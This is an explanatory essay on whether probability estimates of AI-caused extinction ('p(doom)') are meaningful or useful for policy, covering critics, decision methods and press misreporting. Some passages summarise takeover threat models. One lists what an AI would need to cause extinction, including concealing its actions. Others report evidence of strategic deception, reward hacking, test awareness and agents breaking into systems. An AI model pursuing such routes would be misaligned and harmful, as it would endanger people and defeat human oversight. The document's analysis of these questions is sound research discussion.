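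Kay's favourite example of the harm that numbers can do is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 about whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. According to Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, the head of the CIA team was 95% sure that bin Laden was there, most of the others said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama told them it was a coin flip, and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay thinks Obama was right to see that he had to choose without knowing. Still, Obama knew from the figures that none of these advisers thought the chance was tiny. If the raid was worth attempting at 30%, he could ignore their disagreement.

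UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020) accepts that forecasters should be humble but argues for keeping the models, with wide error bars and room for the unexpected. It also advises people never to bet more than they can afford to lose. That advice is hard to apply to AI because critics of a pause in AI development think pausing would also mean giving up a great deal.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

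Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a narrower case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but they accept that unique events can have probabilities and don't mind if academics or companies make such forecasts.

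Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. By their reasoning, a government that restricts AI because someone estimates a 10% chance of doom also owes the public an explanation of the evidence for that estimate. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI risk.

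The usual way to estimate a probability is to count how often an event happened in a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer can choose among several sets of drivers, and its estimates might differ by 20% depending on the choice, which is accurate enough for insurance. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

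A forecaster without past cases may still have a tested theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a species like ours, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests suggest how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of models that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it has no bearing on whether people could control the AGI.

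That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which someone might trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a brilliant election forecaster who predicted an alien landing would convince nobody, because the two subjects are too different. They add that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration, because by their calculation it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

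This last claim is too strong. The totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, roughly a thousand would be enough under the first rule. Larger exaggerations could be detected with fewer questions. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million, probably none would happen. If the 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening. So a tournament could test people on rare events, but the argument is still right that a good record on coups and floods might not carry over to AI.

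Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues instead that events cannot show a p(doom) to be mistaken. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have contradicted him, but nothing would contradict a forecaster who moved a p(doom) from 5% to 7.5%.

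Estimates for short periods can be tested to some extent. If companies develop AI as fast as possible for three years and no takeover happens, that would be weak evidence against Christiano's estimate of about 50%, because the outcome was twice as likely if the risk was near zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies just as much to "about 10%" or "between 1% and 20%" as to a more precise figure. Some people object only to the number of digits, and rounding would satisfy them. They would accept "about 45%" for the chance of a crewed Mars landing by 2050 but laugh at 45.11782%. The blogger Scott Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't measure how much the speaker knows. Heads has a 50% chance with a fair coin, and also with a coin that someone has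 weighted in an unknown direction. He adds that the last digit is informative when it comes from the best forecasters, since events they call 23% likely happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

### Whether refusing a number avoids having one

In Gina and Hugh's example, a halt was worthwhile only if the risk of doom was above 12%. Officials may sincerely say that they have no idea what the risk is, but they can't avoid acting as though it is below 12% if they let companies continue, or above 12% if they stop them.

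People who dislike numerical estimates of doom often make comparisons that also express how likely they think it is. Scribner reports that LeCun calls any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, and also that he thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Ranking the two dangers this way puts an upper limit on the probability of doom, because it must be lower than the probability of a nuclear holocaust.

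However, this reply supports only a range for p(doom), rather than a single number. A government that continues has committed itself to a probability below 12%, but it doesn't have to choose between 1% and 8%. For many decisions, officials need to know only whether the probability is above or below a threshold.

The lack of a reference class is also less decisive than it seems, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Cosmos Institute cites on the other side of the argument, holds that every probability for a single event depends on which reference class is chosen. If that choice alone made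 a probability worthless, election forecasts would be worthless too.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to build reference classes for extinction or takeover by AI. He offered the results as a starting point for people to adjust by intuition, and advised against treating them as final.

The main difficulty is that plausible reference classes give very different answers. Alexander gives two examples in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. A more intelligent species has also arisen from an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and each time, on his rather simplified account of evolution, the new species wiped out its predecessor. If something has happened in s of n cases, a standard rule puts the chance that it will happen next time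 at (s + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species.

LessWrong users call an argument over which comparison to use "reference class tennis". Election forecasters can test their comparisons against results, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

Alexander wrote the post in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction by AI was one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference from "we have no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what to expect, and that would hardly reassure them. Listing 99 harmless explanations, such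 as missionaries, scientists or an empty wreck, would not show that the deadly one had a 1% chance, because the explanations needn't be equally likely.

The same problem affects Alexander's claim that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, which treats two possibilities as equal just as the list treats a hundred as equal. Someone who knew nothing about whether AI, war or disease would be the first to wipe out humanity would have to give each 50%, for a total of 150%. Alexander accepts that people do know relevant things about AI, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and his own estimate in the post was 33%.

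The opposite inference, that nobody knows and so development must stop, is no better. Narayanan and Kapoor make neither inference in its crude form. They want governments to act, and they put the burden of proof on people who would restrict others' freedom, a political principle that doesn't depend on the risk being low. But they also say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting below the essay asks how they can know this if estimates of the risk are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

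### Choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists have several methods for people who can't settle on one probability. Suppose a government must either pause AI development until it is safe, let it continue, or let it continue while preparing to stop at the first serious warning. Preparing to stop would require monitoring data centres and agreeing on rules in advance. The table gives the loss in each case, counting doom as 100 points and a pause as 12, as before.

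| Policy | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control, and gives warning | AI is hard to control, and gives no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pause | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Continue, but prepare to stop | 2 | 14 | 102 |

With a single probability, the choice between the first two rows again depends only on which side of 12% it falls.

Someone who can't justify a single probability might use the set of all probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. If the set runs from 1% to 40%, the expected loss from continuing is between 1 and 40 points, while the loss from pausing is 12. One option is clearly better only if it is better for every probability in the set, so here either choice is permissible. A set from 15% to 40% would favour pausing, and one from 1% to 10% would favour continuing.

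The method reflects how little we know, but it yields no recommendation in the cases people argue about. Its endpoints also need a defence, since Narayanan and Kapoor could ask why the set starts at 1% and not at 0.1%. And a government that reviewed its policy every year could pause one year and continue the next without breaking the rule, which would lose it some of the benefits of AI and still leave it facing the danger.

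The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Continuing could lose 100 points and pausing could lose only 12, so under this rule the government should pause. The usual objection is that maximin would require a pause even if the chance that AI is hard to control were one in a billion.

The recommendation also reverses if a fourth future is added, in which another country ignores the pause and builds AI that nobody can control. Pausing could then lose 112 points, because the government would give up the benefits and doom would happen anyway, while continuing could still lose only 100. Under maximin, the government should therefore continue, however unlikely that future is. Leaving it out as too unlikely would require a judgement about probability.

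People can also combine the two methods by choosing the option whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. If the set runs from 1% to 40%, the worst expected loss is 40 points for continuing and 12 for pausing, so under this rule the government should pause. The result depends on the highest estimate that anyone manages to include, and the lower figures have no influence.

In robust decision making, analysts start with plans instead of forecasts. They test each plan in many possible futures, find where it fails and try to improve it. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization and Bayesian mindset* recommends this method in place of explicit probabilities. Kay similarly advises choosing a plan that is resilient and good enough over one that would be ideal if a forecast were right.

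If the government can tolerate a loss of up to 15 points, pausing is tolerable in all three futures in the table, preparing to stop in two, and continuing in only one. Pausing is therefore the best choice under this method. That could change if research established that there would be a warning if AI were dangerous. Preparing to stop would then be tolerable too, and it would lose far fewer points than pausing if AI turned out to be easy to control.

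But the answer depends on the limit. If the government can tolerate only 10 points, pausing fails in every future, while each of the other plans passes in one. Counting futures also weights them equally, so an analyst could change the result by splitting one future into several, as with the list of explanations for the starship.

Preparing to stop fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test, taken literally, because it scores 2 points worse than simply continuing if AI is easy to control. But it scores 86 points better if AI is hard to control and there is warning, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that future is above about 2.3%. A government can make this decision without a precise estimate, but it has to give the dangerous future some weight.

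Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one. They fund several approaches at once, favour cheap steps that they can reverse, and set thresholds for observable harm. These habits are sensible, but they don't determine how much to spend. Someone who puts the risk at 30% should presumably spend more than someone who puts it at 0.1%.

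A more radical alternative is to drop the calculation. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes that people suggest actions, criticize them, and choose the one that best survives criticism, repeating the process more often for important decisions. This can eliminate bad plans, but the strongest criticisms of two opposing plans could both be correct. The strongest criticism of pausing is that people would lose the benefits of AI, and the strongest criticism of continuing is that everyone might die. Anyone weighing these against each other will want to know how likely the deaths are.

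### What official and research reports do

In 2025, the American research organisation RAND studied the risk of human extinction from AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, gives no probability in his Scientific American article about it, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team knew of forecasts of between 0 and 10% by 2100 but doubted they were useful for policy. The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried.

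The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, though a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone if AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. To succeed, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and conceal its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

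Unlike a p(doom), these findings suggest which protections would help, such as limits on the gases and better pandemic surveillance. But the study covers three familiar threats, so it can't rule out methods that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't support Vermeer's view that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. People who valued those benefits highly would still give them up if they thought extinction was 90% likely. His conclusion assumes a much lower risk, although his team chose not to estimate it.

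Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Their summary and key findings on loss of control give no probability either. They explain that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" because experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be.

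Bengio, who chaired the report, and Hinton, one of its senior advisers, have both stated a p(doom) as individuals. Narayanan was also a senior adviser, and Kapoor was in the writing group. Although the report gives no p(doom), it includes forecasts of AI capabilities and four scenarios for progress up to 2030. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, as they think forecasts of technical milestones can be useful to governments.

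The report found that systems at the time lacked the abilities to escape human control, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025. By September 2026, Scribner was describing recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* scored how plausible loss of control was, based on the quality of the tests behind each claim. It found some support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, in which a system finds loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task. It found highly contested evidence for situational awareness, such as a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues, however, had written that leading models were starting to show this awareness reliably. The overall score was "weak plausibility", but the review warns that this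 reflects immature tests and does not show that the risk is low, so it avoids the safe uncertainty fallacy.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also gives no quantitative estimate, to keep to the limited evidence and avoid broad speculation. It notes, however, that a bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. Such a law would require officials to describe that likelihood in words or numbers, even if the evidence was still thin.

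## The view that trading numbers spoils discussion

Some people decline to state a p(doom) without denying that they have one. Neel Nanda, who has led research at Google DeepMind on how AI systems work internally, gave an interviewer two reasons for declining. He wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and he thought the habit of asking people for quick guesses makes them seem more important than they are.

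Low confidence alone is a weak reason to refuse, because Nanda could have given a number and said how much it might change, as Lewis recommends. But a caveat doesn't help much if the audience remembers only the number, and each expert who answers makes the question seem more important. These concerns would apply even to someone with a well-founded estimate.

### Yudkowsky's five objections

Yudkowsky made five objections to p(doom) in the thread where he proposed asking for a policy instead. One is that people should want to know the risk given particular actions. Another is that two people who give the same number may have completely different models of the problem, as Ann and Ben did.

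He also objects to what the numbers do to people's thinking. He describes them as rough log-odds and thinks forcing intuitions into that form may do "violence to your own mind", so he doesn't do it. He says most people lack even elementary training in calibration, yet others demand a number from them. He thinks the number's real social role is as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder for people to think calmly about the factual questions. In his view, those questions should come first, and an overall guess only at the very end.

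The claim about violence to the mind has the least support. In the discussion below *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant had often seen Yudkowsky make the claim but had never seen him defend it at length, and thought the benefits of using numbers outweighed the harm. One benefit is that numbers make it easier to check whether estimates are consistent. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, but a 5% chance of killing at least a billion people by then, contradicts themselves. They might not notice the contradiction if they only called the first "worrying" and the second "fairly unlikely".

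Another participant compared the number to the last sentence of an essay. It summarises what a person thinks but conveys very little about how they reached that view, and people don't write essays to reword the conclusion. This seems right, and it is compatible with the case for checking. Arithmetic can show that two beliefs conflict, but a person has to go back to the reasons to decide which one to give up.

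The objection about training is a reason to ask fewer people, or to give them practice first. It doesn't apply to experienced forecasters, although their skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to the probability of doom.

A critic who also disliked Yudkowsky's policy question gave an example of the number working like an astrological sign. People with a high p(doom) often say that people with a low one should be ignored, and vice versa. The critic called this evaporative cooling, which usually means that a group becomes more extreme as its moderate members leave or stop being heard.

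Refusing to answer doesn't keep a person off the lists, either. Shendruk published a table of well-known people's estimates that puts Yudkowsky at above 95% and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at above 0%, a range that includes almost every possible estimate.

The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread is milder. It accepts that discussing p(doom) has some use and objects mainly to people's fixation on it. It even suggests that people who don't plan to study the arguments could reasonably defer to a vague consensus among those they trust.

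### How deferring to others spoils an average

If many people guess the number of beans in a jar, the average is often close to the truth, because some guess too high, others too low, and the errors cancel. This works much less well if people see each other's guesses. Suppose the first person writes down 1,000. The second is an expert who thinks there are 5,000 beans, but she sees the first guess, worries that hers is too high, and writes 3,000.

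The expert has acted sensibly if she only wants her own guess to be accurate. But the two written guesses average 2,000, while the two people's original estimates average 3,000, because the first person's opinion has counted twice, once in that person's own guess and again in the expert's.

More guesses don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose three more people privately think there are 4,000, 6,000 and 4,000 beans, and each moves halfway towards the average of the guesses already on the paper. The five private guesses average 4,000, but the five written ones average only about 2,900. Because the first guess came first, it has nearly half the weight in that average instead of a fifth. The written guesses also now look like an expert consensus, which makes the next person more reluctant to disagree.

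The same thing can happen with p(doom). Hinton's estimate of 10–20% already allows for other people's opinions, so averaging it with their estimates counts those opinions twice. The estimate he gives before allowing for them, above 50%, is the better one to include in an average. The 10–20% estimate is better for someone relying on his judgement alone.

An average of inside views can include numbers that the people who gave them don't believe. A researcher who can't describe in detail any way for superintelligence to go well, for example, might report an inside view of nearly 100% without believing that doom is anywhere near certain.

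### Stating how far the evidence moved you

An alternative is for people to say how far a piece of evidence moved them. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which here means how probable the evidence is if humanity survives, divided by how probable it is if humanity doesn't. The rule for updating is

new odds of doom = old odds of doom ÷ likelihood ratio.

Imagine a pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He has no particular evidence for this and may just have a gloomy temperament. He then learns about a promising technique that solves part of the problem of aligning AI. He doubts anyone will solve the rest in time, but his odds of doom fall to 9 to 1.

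If someone asks for his p(doom), he will say 90%, which will sound like only bad news. But his odds of doom have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, so he thinks the evidence is 11 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. A listener who starts at even odds and trusts his assessment of the technique should move to 1:11, or about 8%. If she had heard only his 90% and treated it as expert opinion, she would probably have become more worried.

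This method keeps the pessimist's temperament out of the listener's estimate, but she can still count the same evidence twice. If two people have read about the same technique and both report a ratio of 11, a listener who divides her odds by both will go from 50% to below 1% because of a single piece of evidence. To avoid this, people have to say what the evidence is as well as how strong it is.

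People can also disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks the hard part of alignment lies elsewhere may put it close to 1. And a government can't use the ratios alone to decide whether to halt AI development. In the earlier example, a halt was worthwhile only if the risk was above 12%, so officials would still need a starting estimate to update. The method is better suited to two people who want to learn from each other. Another participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread suggested a simpler version, which is to ask what would change someone's p(doom) instead of what it is.

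### Hubinger's estimate in the press

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied online that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believed. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added a similar warning.

| Researcher | What AI might do | When | Probability |
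|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Kill everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | Kill all humans | Within the next decade | Above 10% |
| Marks | Cause extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly in the next few years | None given |

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quoted all three researchers but opened by saying that they had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline, while Hubinger's runs to 2036. Less than two hours later, Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) cited the Axios article and repeated the shorter deadline for all three.

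Shendruk's newsletter followed a week later. It quoted the ten years correctly, then changed them to 2030. On 21 September, The Irish Times ran a column headlined *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The headline pairs a percentage like Hubinger's with a deadline like Coxon's.

If the risk is spread evenly over time, the earlier date more than doubles the estimate. With a 10% risk over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030, continuing at the same rate, would add up to about 22% over the ten years. The increase may be even larger, since Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and presumably expects most of the danger to come later.

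Other writers changed the estimate in different ways. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten-year period but dropped "more than" from the headline. She also wrote that the estimate applied "without proper safeguards", a condition not in Hubinger's post. If he had meant to include it, his unconditional estimate could have been much lower. CBS News kept "more than 10%" in its headline but left out the ten-year period.

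The summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* attributes the belief that AI could kill everyone within a decade to Hubinger's whole company. Hubinger did write "we" when he said that AI could kill all humans, but he gave the figure and the ten-year timeframe as his personal view. Scribner, by contrast, wrote of a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion.

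News reports could state the estimate accurately in few words. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, included both the "over" and the ten-year period in a headline. The BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) also included both, and noted that Hubinger hadn't explained how he thought AI might wipe people out.

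Hubinger also wrote in his post that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to solve it. Readers could examine that statement more easily than his number, by asking the company what such a plan would need or why it was continuing without one. Most of the headlines featured the percentage instead, as someone who thinks numbers crowd out reasons would expect.

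However, the warnings without numbers didn't obviously fare better. The mistaken deadline seems to have started with Coxon's post, which had no percentage, and VandeHei and Allen complained that the warnings were "vague" and impossible to assess. People also discussed policy despite the number. Maxwell reported that a former British minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence and that members of the US House of Representatives had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act".

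These are individual cases, and nobody has measured the effect of the number itself. A resignation and several earlier incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems were also part of the story's background, and either could explain much of the attention. A test of the number's effect would give similar groups of readers the same warning with and without it and compare what they discussed.

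### Gold, Harford and Gowers

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate based on evidence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks there is no such evidence, whereas epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks to study. Gold accepts that technical people can usefully put probabilities on their beliefs to compare and update them, but he wants them to warn the public by explaining what could go wrong, without giving a number.

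Gold is probably right that many readers will misunderstand a credence, although he offers no evidence of how many do. His point that Hubinger only graduated in 2019 is weaker. If no field has a record of predicting such events, a longer career wouldn't provide one, and Hinton, whose career is much longer, still calls his own estimate a guess. But if writers leave the number out, readers will guess it themselves, because "AI could kill everyone" is compatible with both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-two chance.

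Harford argues that people often make predictions for reasons other than to describe the future. Some such forecasts are small talk, which he calls "cognitive snack food", and others are bids for attention or reputation. He gives the example of an astrologer who had correctly predicted a death at the court of Louis XI of France. The king planned to execute the astrologer, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

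Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. It gave too little thought to whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, which mattered more to the company than the total. A p(doom) can have the same fault, since it gives a total without describing what is likely to go wrong. But this is a reason to add detail to the number rather than drop it, because the mainframe company would still have needed some idea of demand.

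Harford's column also gives an example of useful numbers. He reports on a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters of several sizes, on the theory that smaller losses will be observed and may reveal something about larger ones. These forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than twice the 2050 one, even though it is for a worse disaster and an earlier date. Readers can see how strongly the two disagree because both gave a probability, an event and a deadline.

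Gowers wrote in October, after the subject had become what he calls a hot topic. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be, and he says he is still far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. Instead he examines the arguments in layers: people's first thoughts on the subject, the standard replies, and the replies to those replies. He hopes people who dismiss the danger for first-layer reasons will at least learn that there are answers to those reasons.

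Gowers's own experience shows that a discussion can fail without anyone trading numbers. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which the host never released. Gowers had argued that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He suspects the recording stayed private mainly because he offered little beyond first-layer arguments, which did not interest Yudkowsky.

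Numbers do play a part in his account, though. For some time he had avoided reading about the danger because he was afraid of what he might come to believe. His example is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, which he says isn't an extreme view in some circles. He wondered whether, if he believed that, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. The specific number made the moral demand vivid to him, but that demand was also why he had avoided the subject.

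### Christiano's conditional figure in November

Christiano's estimate of a takeover within three years was conditional on how fast companies develop AI. EconoTimes misstated that condition in its headline, but readers could still see that the risk depended on what companies did.

People reporting a forecast can also leave out its conditions. Patel published his interview with Christiano under a headline warning that AI systems able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away. The summary below it gave this a one in three chance "absent any slowing down", but the headline left out both the probability and the condition. Mowshowitz's account left out the three years, much as the CBS News headline left out Hubinger's ten.

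The comparison can't show that conditional estimates are repeated more accurately, because Christiano had a lecture and a 99-minute interview to explain himself, while Hubinger wrote a few sentences in reply to a colleague's resignation, and mostly different outlets covered the two stories. But Hubinger's post included no condition for writers to repeat, so Maxwell had to add herself that the risk depended on safeguards.

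## The case for keeping the single number

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks p(doom) is a very important concept and is glad that people discuss it. He answered Nielsen by comparing it to the question of who will win a war, and also to the question of whether a new coronavirus will overwhelm the country's hospitals.

His hospital example also shows who needs a total. Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 60% chance of a lockdown. With a lockdown, she puts the chance that her wards overflow at 10%, and without one at 70%. Her total is

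0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 6% + 28% = 34%.

She can't order a lockdown, but she has to decide today whether to rent extra beds, which is worthwhile if the chance of overflowing is above 25%. The chance is 34%, so she should rent them. The health minister, who can order a lockdown, needs the 10% and the 70% instead.

Most people are in the manager's position with AI, since they have almost no say in whether companies race. The comparison weakens when doom means extinction, because no preparation like renting beds would help. A total probability still matters for some private decisions, such as how much to save for old age, and for preparing for disasters that people would survive.

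One critic told Kokotajlo that a war is more or less won or lost, whereas the arrival of powerful AI could turn out in many ways, so asking for the chance of "doom" wrongly treats it as having only two outcomes. Kokotajlo thinks the reverse is true. Wars end in anything from annihilation to total victory, and often in a negotiated settlement, while he expects AI to end mostly in total victory for one side, usually the AI systems. If he is right, a single number leaves out little. It leaves out much more for someone who shares the view of Christiano, whose estimates divide the bad outcomes among takeovers that kill most people, takeovers that don't, and disasters without any takeover.

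Kokotajlo also has a practical reason for keeping the number. He thinks much harm comes from people whose p(doom) is too low, such as employees of AI companies who feel that things will probably be fine, and so keep making systems more capable or avoid causing trouble. He says something like this might be reasonable if the risk were about 5%, but not if doom is the default and survival requires people to work very hard and coordinate well.

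### Totals that people already imply

Anyone who has conditional estimates, and a view of how likely each condition is, already has a total, whether or not they have worked it out. Declining to state it can hide the more worrying part of what they believe. Suppose the head of an AI company says publicly that the risk is only 2% if everyone is careful. Privately, he puts it at 60% if they aren't, and thinks there is a 90% chance that they won't be. His total is

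0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 2% = 54.2%.

His public statement is true, but a listener who asked for his p(doom) would learn much more.

A total is also informative alongside conditional estimates. A listener couldn't work out Ann's two separate estimates from her 20% alone, but with all three numbers they can work out what she expects companies to do. If someone puts the risk at 40% without a treaty and 10% with one, a total of 13% means they think a treaty is 90% likely, and a total of 37% means they think it is 10% likely. A total of 50% would be a mistake, because the total is a weighted average of the two estimates and can't be higher than both.

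The argument fails for someone who has no view of how likely a treaty is, because their estimates imply only that the total is between 10% and 40%.

Scott Alexander's figures show how far an implied total can be from the numbers a person states. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), which he wrote after someone misinterpreted him, he defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. At companies' current level of effort on safety, he puts the chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to do so at 20%. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way. Assuming that AIs which want to eliminate humanity succeed, the chance of one or the other is

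20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%,

given that AI passes the point of no return at all. A reader who remembered only the 20% would think him less than half as worried as he is about the future as a whole.

The total also lets readers check his other figures. If companies did only as much for safety as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would raise the 20% for elimination to 50%. With the same 30% for everything else, the total would be 65%, which is 21 points higher than at current effort. He also says that having a really good alignment team with years to work, rather than a mediocre one that its company treats as an afterthought, lowers p(doom) by 20 percentage points. If those two teams roughly match the two levels of effort, the 20 points agree well with the 21-point gap in the total, which includes the other lasting harms, but not with the 30-point gap for elimination alone.

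Even people who work mainly with conditional estimates may want a total. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread is constantly deciding whether to help in worlds like Greenblatt's Plan A or worlds like Plan D. This person finds estimates of the risk under a particular strategy and particular facts about misalignment most valuable, and thinks dates matter more than the total because they affect decisions more directly. Yet they consider "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question, and think it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom line when discussing the risk.

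Most people also find an overall probability easier to give than the alternatives. The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* approves of Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, but says it is noticeably harder to answer, whereas people probably already have an implicit p(doom).

### Shapira's one bit

Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, likes asking guests for their p(doom), though he thinks the answer may carry only about one bit of useful information. That bit is whether the guest's p(doom) falls between 10% and 90% or the guest is very confident one way or the other. He calls it a high-order bit, like the leftmost digit of a number, which affects the number's size the most.

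A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Shapira says that more than a third of his guests don't accept the range of 10–90%. Some give a figure like 0.1%, and others dispute whether the question makes sense. If exactly a third reject the range, the answer carries

−(1/3) × log₂(1/3) − (2/3) × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

so "about one bit" is accurate. Whether it is an important bit depends on how well it predicts the rest of what someone believes. Shapira says that guests' policy arguments often follow from it, and his main example is a debate he moderated in November 2025 and published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

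Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce AI risks. He argued for banning superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against a ban. According to Shapira, Tegmark's p(doom) was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and this gap explains their policy disagreement well.

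However, both numbers were conditional on no new AI regulation, so neither was an overall p(doom). Shapira asked Ball for the chance of a runaway superintelligence if people just let AI play out without adding regulation, and Ball answered "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said that the chance of losing control was over 90% if AI continued to have nothing like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. He later stressed that this figure was for a world with no regulation, and that he was quite optimistic, partly because he doesn't expect China to allow a race to build something nobody can control.

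He gave no total, but it could be far below 90%. If he thought there was a 70% chance of good regulation, and a 5% risk with it, his total would be

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%.

If he thought good regulation was 95% likely, his overall probability of doom would be about 9%. That is below Shapira's range, but he would want the regulation just as much. In this case the question was useful because it produced two conditional estimates for nearly the same policy.

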